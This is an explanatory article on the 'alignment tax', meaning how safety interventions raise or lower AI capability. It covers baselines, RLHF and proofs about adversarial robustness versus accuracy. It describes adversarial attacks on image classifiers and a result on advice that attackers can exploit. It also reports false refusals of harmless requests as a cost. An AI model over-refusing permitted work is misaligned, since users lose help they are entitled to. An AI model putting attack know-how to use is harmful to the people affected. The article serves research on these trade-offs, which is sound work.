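# When safety interventions improve AI capability and when they cost it

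## What is being measured: costs, gains and baselines

A safety intervention is any change that developers make to an AI model, its training data or its surrounding system to reduce harm, misbehaviour or vulnerability to attack. For example, they may teach a chatbot to decline dangerous requests or remove texts about pathogens from its training data. Such a change can also alter the system's capability, meaning how well it does legitimate tasks on a stated test. Researchers use "alignment tax" and "safety tax" interchangeably for the performance, computation, money or time that a developer loses by making a system safer. When the safer system also performs better than the one it is compared with, they call this a negative alignment tax.

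There is little reason to expect all safety interventions to affect capability in the same way. Deleting documents from a dataset and checking a user's message before it reaches the model, for example, share no mechanism that would push performance in the same direction. Researchers also disagree about what they are trying to increase. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper on the competing meanings of "AI alignment", argues that a realistic intervention can promote alignment in one sense and work against it in another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, treats existing studies of capability loss from safety interventions as measuring different things under particular protocols. It recommends testing safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

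### How a language model is made, and where safety comes in

Most of the recent evidence concerns large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers build them in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers and data workers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, then clean and standardise them. During pretraining, which generally needs large amounts of computation, the model learns to predict this text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

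Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as answers written by people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems and coding, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, come largely from this kind of training.

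According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, capability improvements increasingly come from post-training. Developers also do most of their safety training at this stage, so the two can interfere with each other. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one way this happens in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. Each training step changes the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, to reduce error on the current data. A change that makes refusals more likely can disturb parameters that an earlier skill depended on. They don't claim that this explains every loss, and they list badly chosen data, badly specified objectives, poorly calibrated refusals, and benchmarks that are sensitive to small changes as other possible causes.

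Developers can apply safety interventions before or after post-training. They can filter or add to the pretraining data, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports emerging evidence that this builds strong safeguards into a model. They can also leave the model unchanged and modify the system around it. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) proposes a separate defender that assesses each request, blocks the clearly dangerous ones, and passes the rest to the model with added safety information. A blocked request ends in a refusal, a reply that declines to help. A refusal of a harmless request is a false refusal. In practice, developers stack these measures, a strategy that the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. Stacking makes it harder to tell which layer caused a given loss.

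Agents need to be measured differently from chatbots. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act over many steps, for instance by opening files, sending messages or running code. Developers can limit what it has permission to do. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) proposes judging an agent's action by whether it accomplished the task, stayed within the authority the user granted, and rejected control by an attacker. The usual chatbot score records only whether the model refused or complied, so an agent that finished its task by deleting files it had no permission to touch would count as having complied.

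Before ChatGPT existed, researchers were already asking whether safety interventions reduce capability in image classifiers, which are programs that assign a label to a picture. The typical weakness of these classifiers is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly to fool the model, such as a photograph of a cat with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the classifier on such inputs, but this may make it less accurate on ordinary pictures.

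### From a delay to a difference of scores

The idea of a tax began as a claim about time. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that aligning an advanced AI would take extra code and extra testing, and would rule out doing everything the fastest way. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase itself to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the notion to Yudkowsky. Christiano had in mind a possible tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent, and the tax was the cost "that I incur if I insist on alignment". He posted the slides that October, as paulfchristiano (2019), in *AI alignment landscape*. The researcher Rohin Shah, commenting there, glossed the tax as extra technical cost for safety and pointed out that Christiano attached it only to alignment and not to making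 AI competent. (Christiano's two remedies were to find the will to pay the tax and to make it smaller.)

Measurement began with *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell, Bai and colleagues. They were concerned that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones, but they headed the section "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", allowing for gains as well as losses. As a very light intervention, they placed about 4,600 words of invented conversations, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate, before the model's input, and ran the same tests with and without this prompt. On two tests of writing Python code, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every size.

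In that experiment, changing the formatting of the Lambada questions moved scores by much more than the prompt did, so a small drop in score on one benchmark may be due more to the benchmark than to the safety intervention. Askell and colleagues also defined "aligned" as helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness includes making a clear attempt at the task, which is close to what a capability test rewards, so a gain from alignment in this broad sense need not come from making the model less harmful. They cautioned that more intensive interventions might well reduce capability.

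The common definition is now a subtraction. Sun and colleagues write it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ the pretrained model and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the model after safety training. A positive result is a tax and a negative result a negative tax.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, objects that a before-and-after difference is only an informal notion and proposes a rate between 0 and 1 instead. The proposal assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in the space of a model's internal representations. With a single capability, the rate is the squared overlap between the two directions, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they lie along the same line. Because squaring discards the sign, the rate is 1 whether the directions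 coincide, so that a step towards safety raises capability, or are exactly opposed, so that it lowers capability. Young interprets a rate of 1 to mean that any safety gain requires a capability loss, but on the paper's own definitions this is true only when the directions are opposed. The rate measures how entangled safety and capability are, but one still needs the before-and-after difference to tell whether improving safety raises or lowers capability.

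### The units in which a cost can fall

Safety interventions can lower benchmark scores, but they can also take time and money. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022), written while Leike worked at OpenAI, divides the costs into performance taxes (the aligned model does worse at something than an unaligned baseline), development taxes (researchers' time, computation and pay for human raters) and time-to-deployment taxes (the wait between a pretrained model and one aligned well enough to release). Each can change without the others. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, the assistant OpenAI made from GPT-3 with RLHF, had cost roughly 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Turning the pretrained model into an assistant took about nine months the first time, but by late 2022 the team could do it in three because it could reuse code and data. Leike did not expect this saving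 to last, since more capable models would at some point need different techniques.

Leike also proposed converting lost points into money by counting the extra computation the safer model needs when answering to match the old score. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it must write four answers on a tenth of tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but that seems to be a slip, because the total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original computation, a tax of 30%. The percentage means little without knowing what it is a percentage of. In another of his examples, alignment work done by AI would cost 1% of a new system's development budget before tax, and a tax of 1,000% would raise that only to 11%.

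Benchmarks often miss false refusals. A mathematics test contains few harmless questions that look dangerous, so a model can keep its score while refusing to answer a nurse's question about overdoses. The cautious safeguards on DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Leike counted this as a performance tax, even though the underlying model could have produced the images.

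Filters around a model leave its parameters, and hence its underlying skill, unchanged, but Sun and colleagues note that they add delay to each answer and complexity to the system. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of adding texts about well-behaved AI to pretraining data, includes both lost capability and difficulty of implementation in the safety tax. It argues that developers are more likely to adopt a technique that fits into their existing training pipeline.

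### The choice of baseline

Whether a safety intervention appears to raise or lower a model's capability can depend on the baseline used for comparison. In an invented example, a company gives its model safety training, and the safer model scores 72 out of 100 on a general test. The same model scored 74 before the safety training. The company also trains a copy for equally long on ordinary data with no safety examples, and this copy scores 71. A rival's model scores 75.

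| Baseline (invented figures) | Baseline's score | Safer model's score minus baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before safety training | 74 | −2 | Tax of 2 points |
| Same model after equal extra training on ordinary data | 71 | +1 | Negative tax of 1 point |
| Rival's model | 75 | −3 | Deficit of 3 points, cause unknown |

All three results are correct. The before-and-after comparison measures the total effect of the company's step, but it can't separate the effect of the safety examples from the effect of training for longer. In this example, longer training did harm by itself, lowering the copy's score from 74 to 71. The compute-matched comparison separates the two effects by giving both models the same amount of computation, and the model trained on safety examples scores one point higher than the one trained on ordinary data. But it still scores below 74, where the company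 could have stopped training.

Now suppose the copy had scored 76. The before-and-after tax would still be 2 points, but the compute-matched tax would be 4, because the company gave up an improvement it could have gotten from the same computation. By the same logic, a safety intervention can raise a model's score and still have a cost, if spending the money elsewhere would have raised the score more.

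The rival's score matters most to customers, but it is the worst guide to what caused the gap. The rival may have better data or a larger budget, and its own safety training may already have lowered its score to 75. Undoing the safety training would close only two of the three points.

The one-point gain in the table could also easily be noise, because a score near 72% on a 500-question test has a standard error of about two points.

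Published work does not always use the baseline it names. Sun and colleagues' formula starts from the pretrained model, but their experiments start from the "Instruct" versions of two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which Meta and Alibaba had already post-trained. This is a sensible way to test additional safety training, but it does not measure the combined effect of all the training that turns a base model into a safe assistant. The sign of that combined effect on capability could well be different, because a base model is a poor assistant and almost any training in answering questions makes it more useful.

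### Improving performance and proving useful later

People often conflate the claim that an intervention improves a system's performance with the claim that work begun for safety later proved useful for capability. RLHF is the standard case. The 2024 essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* presents RLHF as the clearest early example of a technique that makes models both safer and more capable. Part of its evidence is that all the leading companies adopted RLHF, including those with little evident concern for safety.

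One reader replied that this stretches the definition. RLHF trains a model towards whatever the raters prefer, and raters can reward helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The reader predicted that if raters rewarded only helpfulness, capability would not suffer and might improve. If so, the harmlessness part still carries a positive tax, and the gain comes from a general method that safety researchers happened to develop. The response in defense of the essay was that the capability improvement is integral to how RLHF works, not a separate application of it.

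The adoption of RLHF is good evidence that safety research can produce commercially valuable methods. It does not show how much harmlessness training reduces capability, because companies adopted that training together with the rest of RLHF. Measuring the reduction would require training the same model twice with the same amount of computation, changing only what the raters reward.

Another comment on the essay compares whole projects rather than two versions of one model, which is close to Yudkowsky's original comparison. Alignment work could make AI systems more useful on average even if the nearest safe version of a truly transformative AI remained harder to build than the nearest dangerous one. Benchmark differences between existing models are evidence about whether alignment work makes systems more useful, but almost no evidence about whether the safe version is harder to build.

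## What proofs say about the conflict between safety and performance

An experiment can show that one safety intervention lowered a score, but not that every other way of achieving the same safety would lower it too, since someone may later find a better method. A proof can rule out a better method, but only for data, attackers and models that fit its assumptions. Researchers mostly dispute whether those assumptions hold for real images or language models, and rarely dispute the algebra.

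Most of the proofs concern image classifiers under attack, because safety has an exact definition there. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed, usually with a limit on how much each pixel can change. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unaltered. Researchers want to know whether raising robust accuracy has to lower clean accuracy.

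### Weak clues that an attacker can flip

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that the two conflict in one simple invented task. The task has two equally likely labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input consists of one strong feature and $d$ weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number from a bell curve with variance 1, centred on $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small.

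One weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all $d$ weak features has the same mean and a variance of only $1/d$. If $\eta \ge 3/\sqrt{d}$, the sign of the average therefore matches the label more than 99% of the time. If the strong feature is right only 95% of the time, a classifier does better by using the average.

The attacker can move every feature by up to $2\eta$. When $d$ is large, this is far too little to reverse the strong feature, but it is enough to move the centre of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. After the attack, the weak features look exactly as they would if the label were the opposite one. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ then has

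$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

The proof works by matching attacked inputs with clean ones. Let $e_R$ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right, and $e_W$ its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Then

$$\text{clean error} = p\,e_R + (1-p)\,e_W \le \delta .$$

Now attack an input whose strong feature is right. Its strong feature still points to $y$, but its weak features point to $-y$, so it looks just like a clean input with label $-y$ and a wrong strong feature. The classifier answers $y$ only as often as it makes mistakes on such clean inputs, which is $e_W$. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked inputs with a wrong strong feature right only at the rate $e_R$. Against this attacker, therefore,

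$$\text{robust accuracy} = p\,e_W + (1-p)\,e_R .$$

Multiplying the clean error by $p/(1-p)$ gives $p\,e_W + \frac{p^2}{1-p}\,e_R$. This product is at least the robust accuracy because $p$ is at least one half. It is also at most $p\delta/(1-p)$.

With $p=0.95$ the multiplier is 19, so a classifier that misclassifies 1% of clean inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

| Clean accuracy (for $p=0.95$) | Highest possible robust accuracy |
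|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the accuracies in the last row of the table. Its clean accuracy is four points lower than that of the classifier with 99% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is at least 76 points higher. The theorem therefore establishes a conflict between clean and robust accuracy, but the loss of clean accuracy it requires in this task is never more than five points.

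More training data wouldn't help, because the bound covers every classifier, including the best possible one. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a standard type of linear classifier, when $\eta$ is slightly larger and $p$ is at most 0.975, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives $p$ for both.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the strong feature is sometimes wrong. If it were always right, the bound would disappear and one classifier could be accurate both with and without an attack. The second is that the attacker is strong enough to reverse the weak features. An attacker limited to $\eta/2$ could only halve their average, and for $\eta \ge 6/\sqrt{d}$ a classifier that used the average would stay above 99% accuracy under attack.

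### Mistakes and near misses

Robust error is the share of inputs on which an attacker can make the classifier wrong. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split it into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}} .$$

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to change its answer. The equation holds for every classifier and every dataset, since any input on which the attacker succeeds was either misclassified from the start or classified correctly but too close to the boundary. The equation doesn't imply a conflict between safety and performance, because both errors could be zero.

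Zhang and colleagues construct a conflict by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into strips as wide as the attacker's reach, with alternating positive and negative labels. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every point lies within reach of a strip with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong on half of them, but an attacker can't change its answers, so its robust error is only 50%.

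But this attack is unusual because it moves an input to a place where the other label is correct, so a classifier that kept its old answer would be wrong. People usually worry about changes that don't affect the right answer, such as a few altered pixels in a photograph of a cat.

The split also led to a training method, TRADES, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big) + \max_{X'}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

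Here $f(X)$ is the classifier's score for an input $X$ with label $Y$, $X'$ is any altered version within reach, and $\phi$ is a penalty that grows as its argument falls. The first term penalizes wrong answers. The second penalizes any change in the answer between the original and altered inputs, without using the true label. The developer chooses $\lambda$. On the striped line, a very large $\lambda$ yields the perfect but fragile classifier, and a $\lambda$ near zero yields the one that always answers "positive". Zhang and colleagues also proved that nobody can tighten the general bound behind the method without assumptions about the data.

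### How far apart real images lie

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real images are not like these invented tasks. They call data $r$-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. They proved that, for such data, some classifier is perfectly accurate and stays correct under any change of size $r$ to an input.

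The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. Suppose an attacker moves a picture of a cat by less than $r$. Every picture of a dog is at least $2r$ from the original, so it is more than $r$ from the altered picture. The altered picture is therefore closer to the original cat than to any dog, and the classifier still labels it "cat".

Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and a restricted version of ImageNet. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

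| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Training distance divided by attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

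All four datasets have the ratio of at least 2 that the theorem requires. Yang and colleagues summarise the ratios as 3 to 7, which fits the first three datasets but not the last. The SVHN figure excludes three of 73,257 training images, which were duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy, and Restricted ImageNet has a few similar cases.

They reply to Tsipras and colleagues that the classes in the invented task aren't separated. The weak features follow bell curves, which extend indefinitely, so their values overlap between the two classes, and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. Both points are correct. But the theorem covers every input that a class could contain, whereas the table covers only the images that someone collected, and this difference matters a great deal when each image has thousands of pixels.

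A dataset drawn from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Suppose the task has 3,072 weak features, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.054$. The attacker can then move each feature by about 0.108, so the dataset passes if every two inputs with different labels are at least 0.217 apart on some feature. Two such inputs differ by less than that on any given weak feature about 12% of the time. A pair fails only if this happens on all 3,072 weak features at once, and the chance of finding such a pair is effectively zero in a dataset of any size that people could collect. Yet no classifier for this task can be both highly accurate and highly robust, so the measured distances are consistent with separated classes but don't rule out a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

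Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on all possible images. They also built example networks that were accurate and robust on some of these datasets, which shows that a neural network can represent such a classifier, though not that ordinary training will find one. They attribute the losses seen in practice to training methods that produce networks that do much better on the training images than on new ones, and report that a standard remedy, dropout, narrowed this gap.

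### A classifier that exists but that nobody can learn

Human vision is probably better evidence that accurate and robust classifiers exist. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) points out that people label photographs well and aren't fooled by tiny pixel changes. Tsipras and colleagues had already considered this objection, noting that people score lower than AI models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

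Prach and Lampert accept that the classifier exists and ask whether a learning method could find it. Their "no free robustness" theorem holds for any number $n$ of training examples. For each $n$ they construct a family of tasks with these properties:

- Every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
- One simple learning method reaches 100% clean accuracy on every task.
- No learning method averages even 51% robust accuracy across the family, where guessing would give 50%.

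In each task, an input has many large features, all $+1$ or $-1$, and one tiny feature. A fixed rule assigns a label to every combination of the large features, and the tiny feature repeats that label at size $\delta$. A model can get perfect clean accuracy by reading the tiny feature. If it knew the rule, it would also get perfect robust accuracy, because the attacker is too weak to flip a large feature. But the rule's labels are chosen as if at random, so seeing the labels of some combinations doesn't help predict the others.

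The attacker erases the tiny feature by setting it to zero. With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training data cover at most 1.2% of them, and on the remaining 98.8% any learning method is right half the time, so its robust accuracy is at most about 50.6%. The theorem also holds for larger training sets, because the construction adds features as $n$ grows.

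The theorem limits robust accuracy but does not imply any loss of clean accuracy. In this construction, though, a classifier that ignores the fragile feature does no better than chance on most clean inputs as well.

The argument would fail if the rule had a pattern, such as labeling by majority vote of the large features, because a learning method could work that out from far fewer examples. Prach and Lampert show that the number of examples needed grows at most exponentially with the number of features $d$. If each feature lies between 0 and 1 and a classifier with margin $\delta$ exists, $37\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^d$ examples are enough to reach 99% robust accuracy at half that margin. Even with only ten features and a margin of 0.1, this bound is 370 billion examples.

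To see whether real images contain anything like the tiny feature, they removed from CIFAR-10 the 512 directions along which the images vary most. Only about 2% of the variation was left, but an ordinary network trained on what remained still classified about 85% of test images correctly. So photographs do contain small features that are useful for prediction, as the construction assumes. The construction also assumes large features that follow no learnable pattern. This seems much less plausible for photographs, and people's success at recognising what photographs show is evidence against it.

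### How correct data can make a model worse

Adversarial training adds altered copies of the training images, each with the correct label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proves that adding these copies can raise the error on ordinary inputs, even when a perfect model exists and the data contain no noise.

They study linear regression, where the correct answer is a weighted sum of the input's features and the model has to learn the weights. Their simplest case has three features. Suppose the true weights are $(1, 0, 1)$, and the only training example is the input $(0, 0, 1)$ with the answer 1. The example fixes the third weight at 1 and leaves the other two undetermined. Among the weights that fit the data, the training method picks those with the smallest sum of squares, so it sets the first two to $(0, 0)$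 when they should be $(1, 0)$.

A wrong weight adds more error when its feature varies more. If the features vary independently around zero, the average squared error on new inputs is each feature's variance times the squared mistake in its weight, summed over all features. If the first two features have variances of 1 and 4 and their weights are off by 1 and 0, the error is $1\cdot 1^2 + 4\cdot 0^2 = 1$.

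Now add the input $(1, 1, 0)$ with its correct answer, 1. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and the choice with the smallest sum of squares is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The error becomes

$$1\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^2 + 4\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^2 = 1.25 .$$

The extra example made the first weight more accurate and the second less accurate. The second had been right by luck, and errors in it counted four times as much. If both variances are 1, the same example lowers the error from 1 to 0.5. For these true weights, the example raises the error only if the second variance is more than three times the first.

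Raghunathan and colleagues derived the general formula

$$L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}} = v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v ,$$

where $L$ is the error on ordinary inputs, $v$ is the change that the extra data make to the weights, $w$ is the part of the true weights that the model still lacks, and $\Sigma$ holds the variances. The first term can't be negative. The second can, and it is what makes extra data harmful. In the example with variances 1 and 4, $v$ is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $w$ is $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, so the terms are 1.25 and −1.5, and the error rises by 0.25.

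According to the formula, extra data can't raise the error if all features vary equally and independently, or if the training data already determine every weight. Adding the input $(1,-1,0)$ with its correct answer would determine both weights exactly and bring the error to zero. This kind of conflict therefore comes from having too little data, unlike the one that Tsipras and colleagues proved, which no amount of data removes. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy less as the training set grew, which better fits a conflict caused by too little data.

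Their remedy is robust self-training, which several groups had proposed in 2019. A developer first trains an ordinary model on the labelled data and uses it to label a large pool of unlabelled inputs. The developer then trains a second model on both sets, requiring it to give the same answer to an input and to its harmless variations. In the linear case, this means choosing the weights whose predictions on ordinary inputs are closest to the first model's, among all weights that fit the labelled data and meet the consistency requirement.

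In the example, $(1,1,0)$ has the same answer as the training input $(0,0,1)$, so it can count as a harmless variation. The first two weights must again add up to 1, but the method now takes the variances into account when measuring closeness, so it minimises $1\cdot\theta_1^2 + 4\cdot\theta_2^2$ and arrives at $(0.8, 0.2)$. The error is $0.04 + 4\cdot 0.04 = 0.2$, compared with 1 for the ordinary model and 1.25 for the model that added the example.

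The same result holds for other numbers, because the true weights always meet the consistency requirement. Moving to the nearest point that meets it can't take the model further from the true weights, as long as distance means error on ordinary inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the second model's ordinary error never exceeds the first model's, and that its error under attack equals its ordinary error. Their proof covers any first model that fits the labelled data, so starting from a better one doesn't bring back the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

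The proof assumes noiseless answers, a linear model, variations that never change the right answer, and enough unlabelled data to know the variances exactly. Neural networks trained on photographs meet none of these conditions perfectly. For these networks, defending against pixel changes still lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs, but the method made the loss smaller.

### Advice that an attacker can also read

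For an AI assistant, the corresponding conflict is between helping people with good intentions and not helping people with bad ones. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) gives an everyday example. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 declined to suggest ways of making a coworker unhappy. When the user claimed to be the likely victim and asked what to expect, it gave a list that a bully could use just as well.

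They model this as a game between a defender and an attacker in which whatever one gains the other loses. Both know the rules but may lack the computing power to find their best strategies, and an AI with more computing power publishes advice. Mattsson and colleagues proved that these properties can't all hold:

- The advice always lets the defender compute her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the advice leaves the attacker unable to compute his.
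- Both players see the same advice and can interpret it equally well.

The reason is that the attacker's best strategy is hard to find from scratch but easy to find once he knows the defender's. He can check which of his moves do best against her strategy. His best strategy mixes only those moves, in proportions he can find by solving linear equations. The proof assumes that he can solve such equations and any problem the defender can solve, and it excludes games with coincidental ties.

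Any two of the properties are compatible if the attacker can't find his best strategy without help. The AI could advise the defender privately, advise everyone, or stay silent. The most important assumption in practice is therefore that the AI can't tell who is asking. The theorem doesn't apply to a developer who can verify that a user is, say, a hospital pharmacist.

The harm to the defender is also limited. In such a game, her best strategy guarantees her a certain result whatever the attacker does, so his new knowledge can't leave her with a worse one. She loses only the chance to benefit from his mistakes. But people who never saw the advice have no such guarantee, and a better-informed attacker could do them serious harm.

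The theorem concerns giving full help in every game, and giving slightly less may avoid the conflict. In one game Mattsson and colleagues describe, a treasure is hidden in one of two places, and two players share it if they both pick the right one. If the AI tells only the defender where it is, she gets three quarters of it on average. If it tells both players, she gets half, the same as with no advice. But they construct another game in which publishing part of what the AI knows gives the defender all the help possible and the attacker none, while publishing everything does not. So the details an assistant includes in an answer can matter a lot, even when it can't tell who will read it.

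### Safety and capability as directions

Young's tax rate, the squared overlap between safety and capability, is part of a larger geometric model of what safety training does inside a language model. At any layer, the language model's internal state is a list of $d$ numbers, or a point in $d$-dimensional space. The safety direction and a given capability direction form an angle $\alpha$ in this space. Safety training moves the state by a distance of at most $B$. This limit represents the penalty developers commonly use to keep a model close to its original version.

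The part of the step that lies along the safety direction is the safety gain $\Delta_S$, and the part along the capability direction is the capability change $\Delta_C$. For a given capability change, the largest possible safety gain is

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2} .$$

This curve is the frontier, so a developer can reach any point on it but can't get beyond it. This is because only movement in the plane containing the two directions affects either quantity, and the step limit keeps that movement within a circle.

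With one capability, the tax rate is $\tau = \cos^2\alpha$. Suppose a developer spends a whole budget of 1 on moving towards safety.

| Cosine of the angle | Tax rate $\tau$ | Safety gain | Capability change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.09 | 1 | −0.3 |
| +0.3 | 0.09 | 1 | +0.3 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| +1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |

The first two cases have the same tax rate, but the developer loses capability in one and gains it in the other. Where the cosine is −0.3, the developer can avoid the loss by stepping only at right angles to the capability direction, as several training methods try to do. The developer then keeps $\sqrt{1-\tau} \approx 0.954$ of the possible safety gain, a loss of less than 5%.

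The frontier reduces to $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$ at an angle of zero and to $\Delta_S = -\Delta_C$ at 180 degrees, which confirms that a tax rate of 1 means a loss only when the two directions are opposed. By Young's definitions, some of the capabilities with the highest tax rates should therefore improve the most from safety training. Young treats the rate as a loss and offers for testing the prediction that the capabilities with the highest rates will suffer most. Researchers who want to run this test should rank capabilities by the signed cosine, not its square.

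Young also claims that holding a capability fixed can strictly improve the trade-off between two safety goals if the goals pull that capability in opposite directions. This is true only after rescaling the gains, because ruling out some steps can't improve the best step available. If two unrelated safety goals have cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 with a capability, the largest equal gain on both is about 0.71 with a budget of 1, whether or not the developer protects the capability. The result is still useful, because the effects on the capability cancel and the developer can protect it without giving up any of that gain.

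Young splits the tax rate into a permanent part and an accidental part, and only the accidental part can shrink as models grow. The permanent part comes from real overlap between tasks. Persuasive writing and manipulation, for instance, may both draw on the skill of modelling a reader's beliefs. The accidental part arises because a model has to fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions, so some of their directions end up close together. If the directions are random, $m$ unrelated capabilities add about $m/d$ to the rate in a model with $d$ dimensions. A hundred capabilities would add about 0.1 with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 with 10,000. If the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions, the accidental part doesn't shrink.

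Young infers from this that the tax should shrink as models grow for skills such as arithmetic and translation, but not for persuasive writing or chemistry. However, random directions are as likely to lean towards safety as away from it, so growth should shrink accidental gains as much as accidental losses. It is also unclear whether growth helps overall. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a different toy model, in which corrections for failures accumulate and use up capability, although its experiments do not test whether this happens. It describes the tax in real networks as spread out, partly recoverable and sometimes negative.

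Young's predictions about size are also untested, and they depend on safety and capability being linear directions and on the training step being small. The model covers only average inputs, and Young expects the tax to be higher when safety must hold against someone searching for the worst input.

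## Experiments on image models

The proofs don't show how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on real photographs. The widest measurement so far is *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), which compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image models, with that of ordinary models. Papers on robust classifiers usually omit this comparison, so a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether making the model robust lowered it by two points or ten.

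For each robust model, Bunzel looked up the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture (the same arrangement and size of layers). Bunzel found an exact match for 90 models, used a closely related architecture for another 94, and found no match for two. The table gives the averages. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes instead of ten, and ImageNet has 1,000.

| Dataset and attack limit | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to matched ordinary model | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to best ordinary model |
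|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) | −17.9 |

The average loss across the 90 exact matches is 8.4 points. The gap to the best ordinary model is larger, but much of it is due to better architectures.

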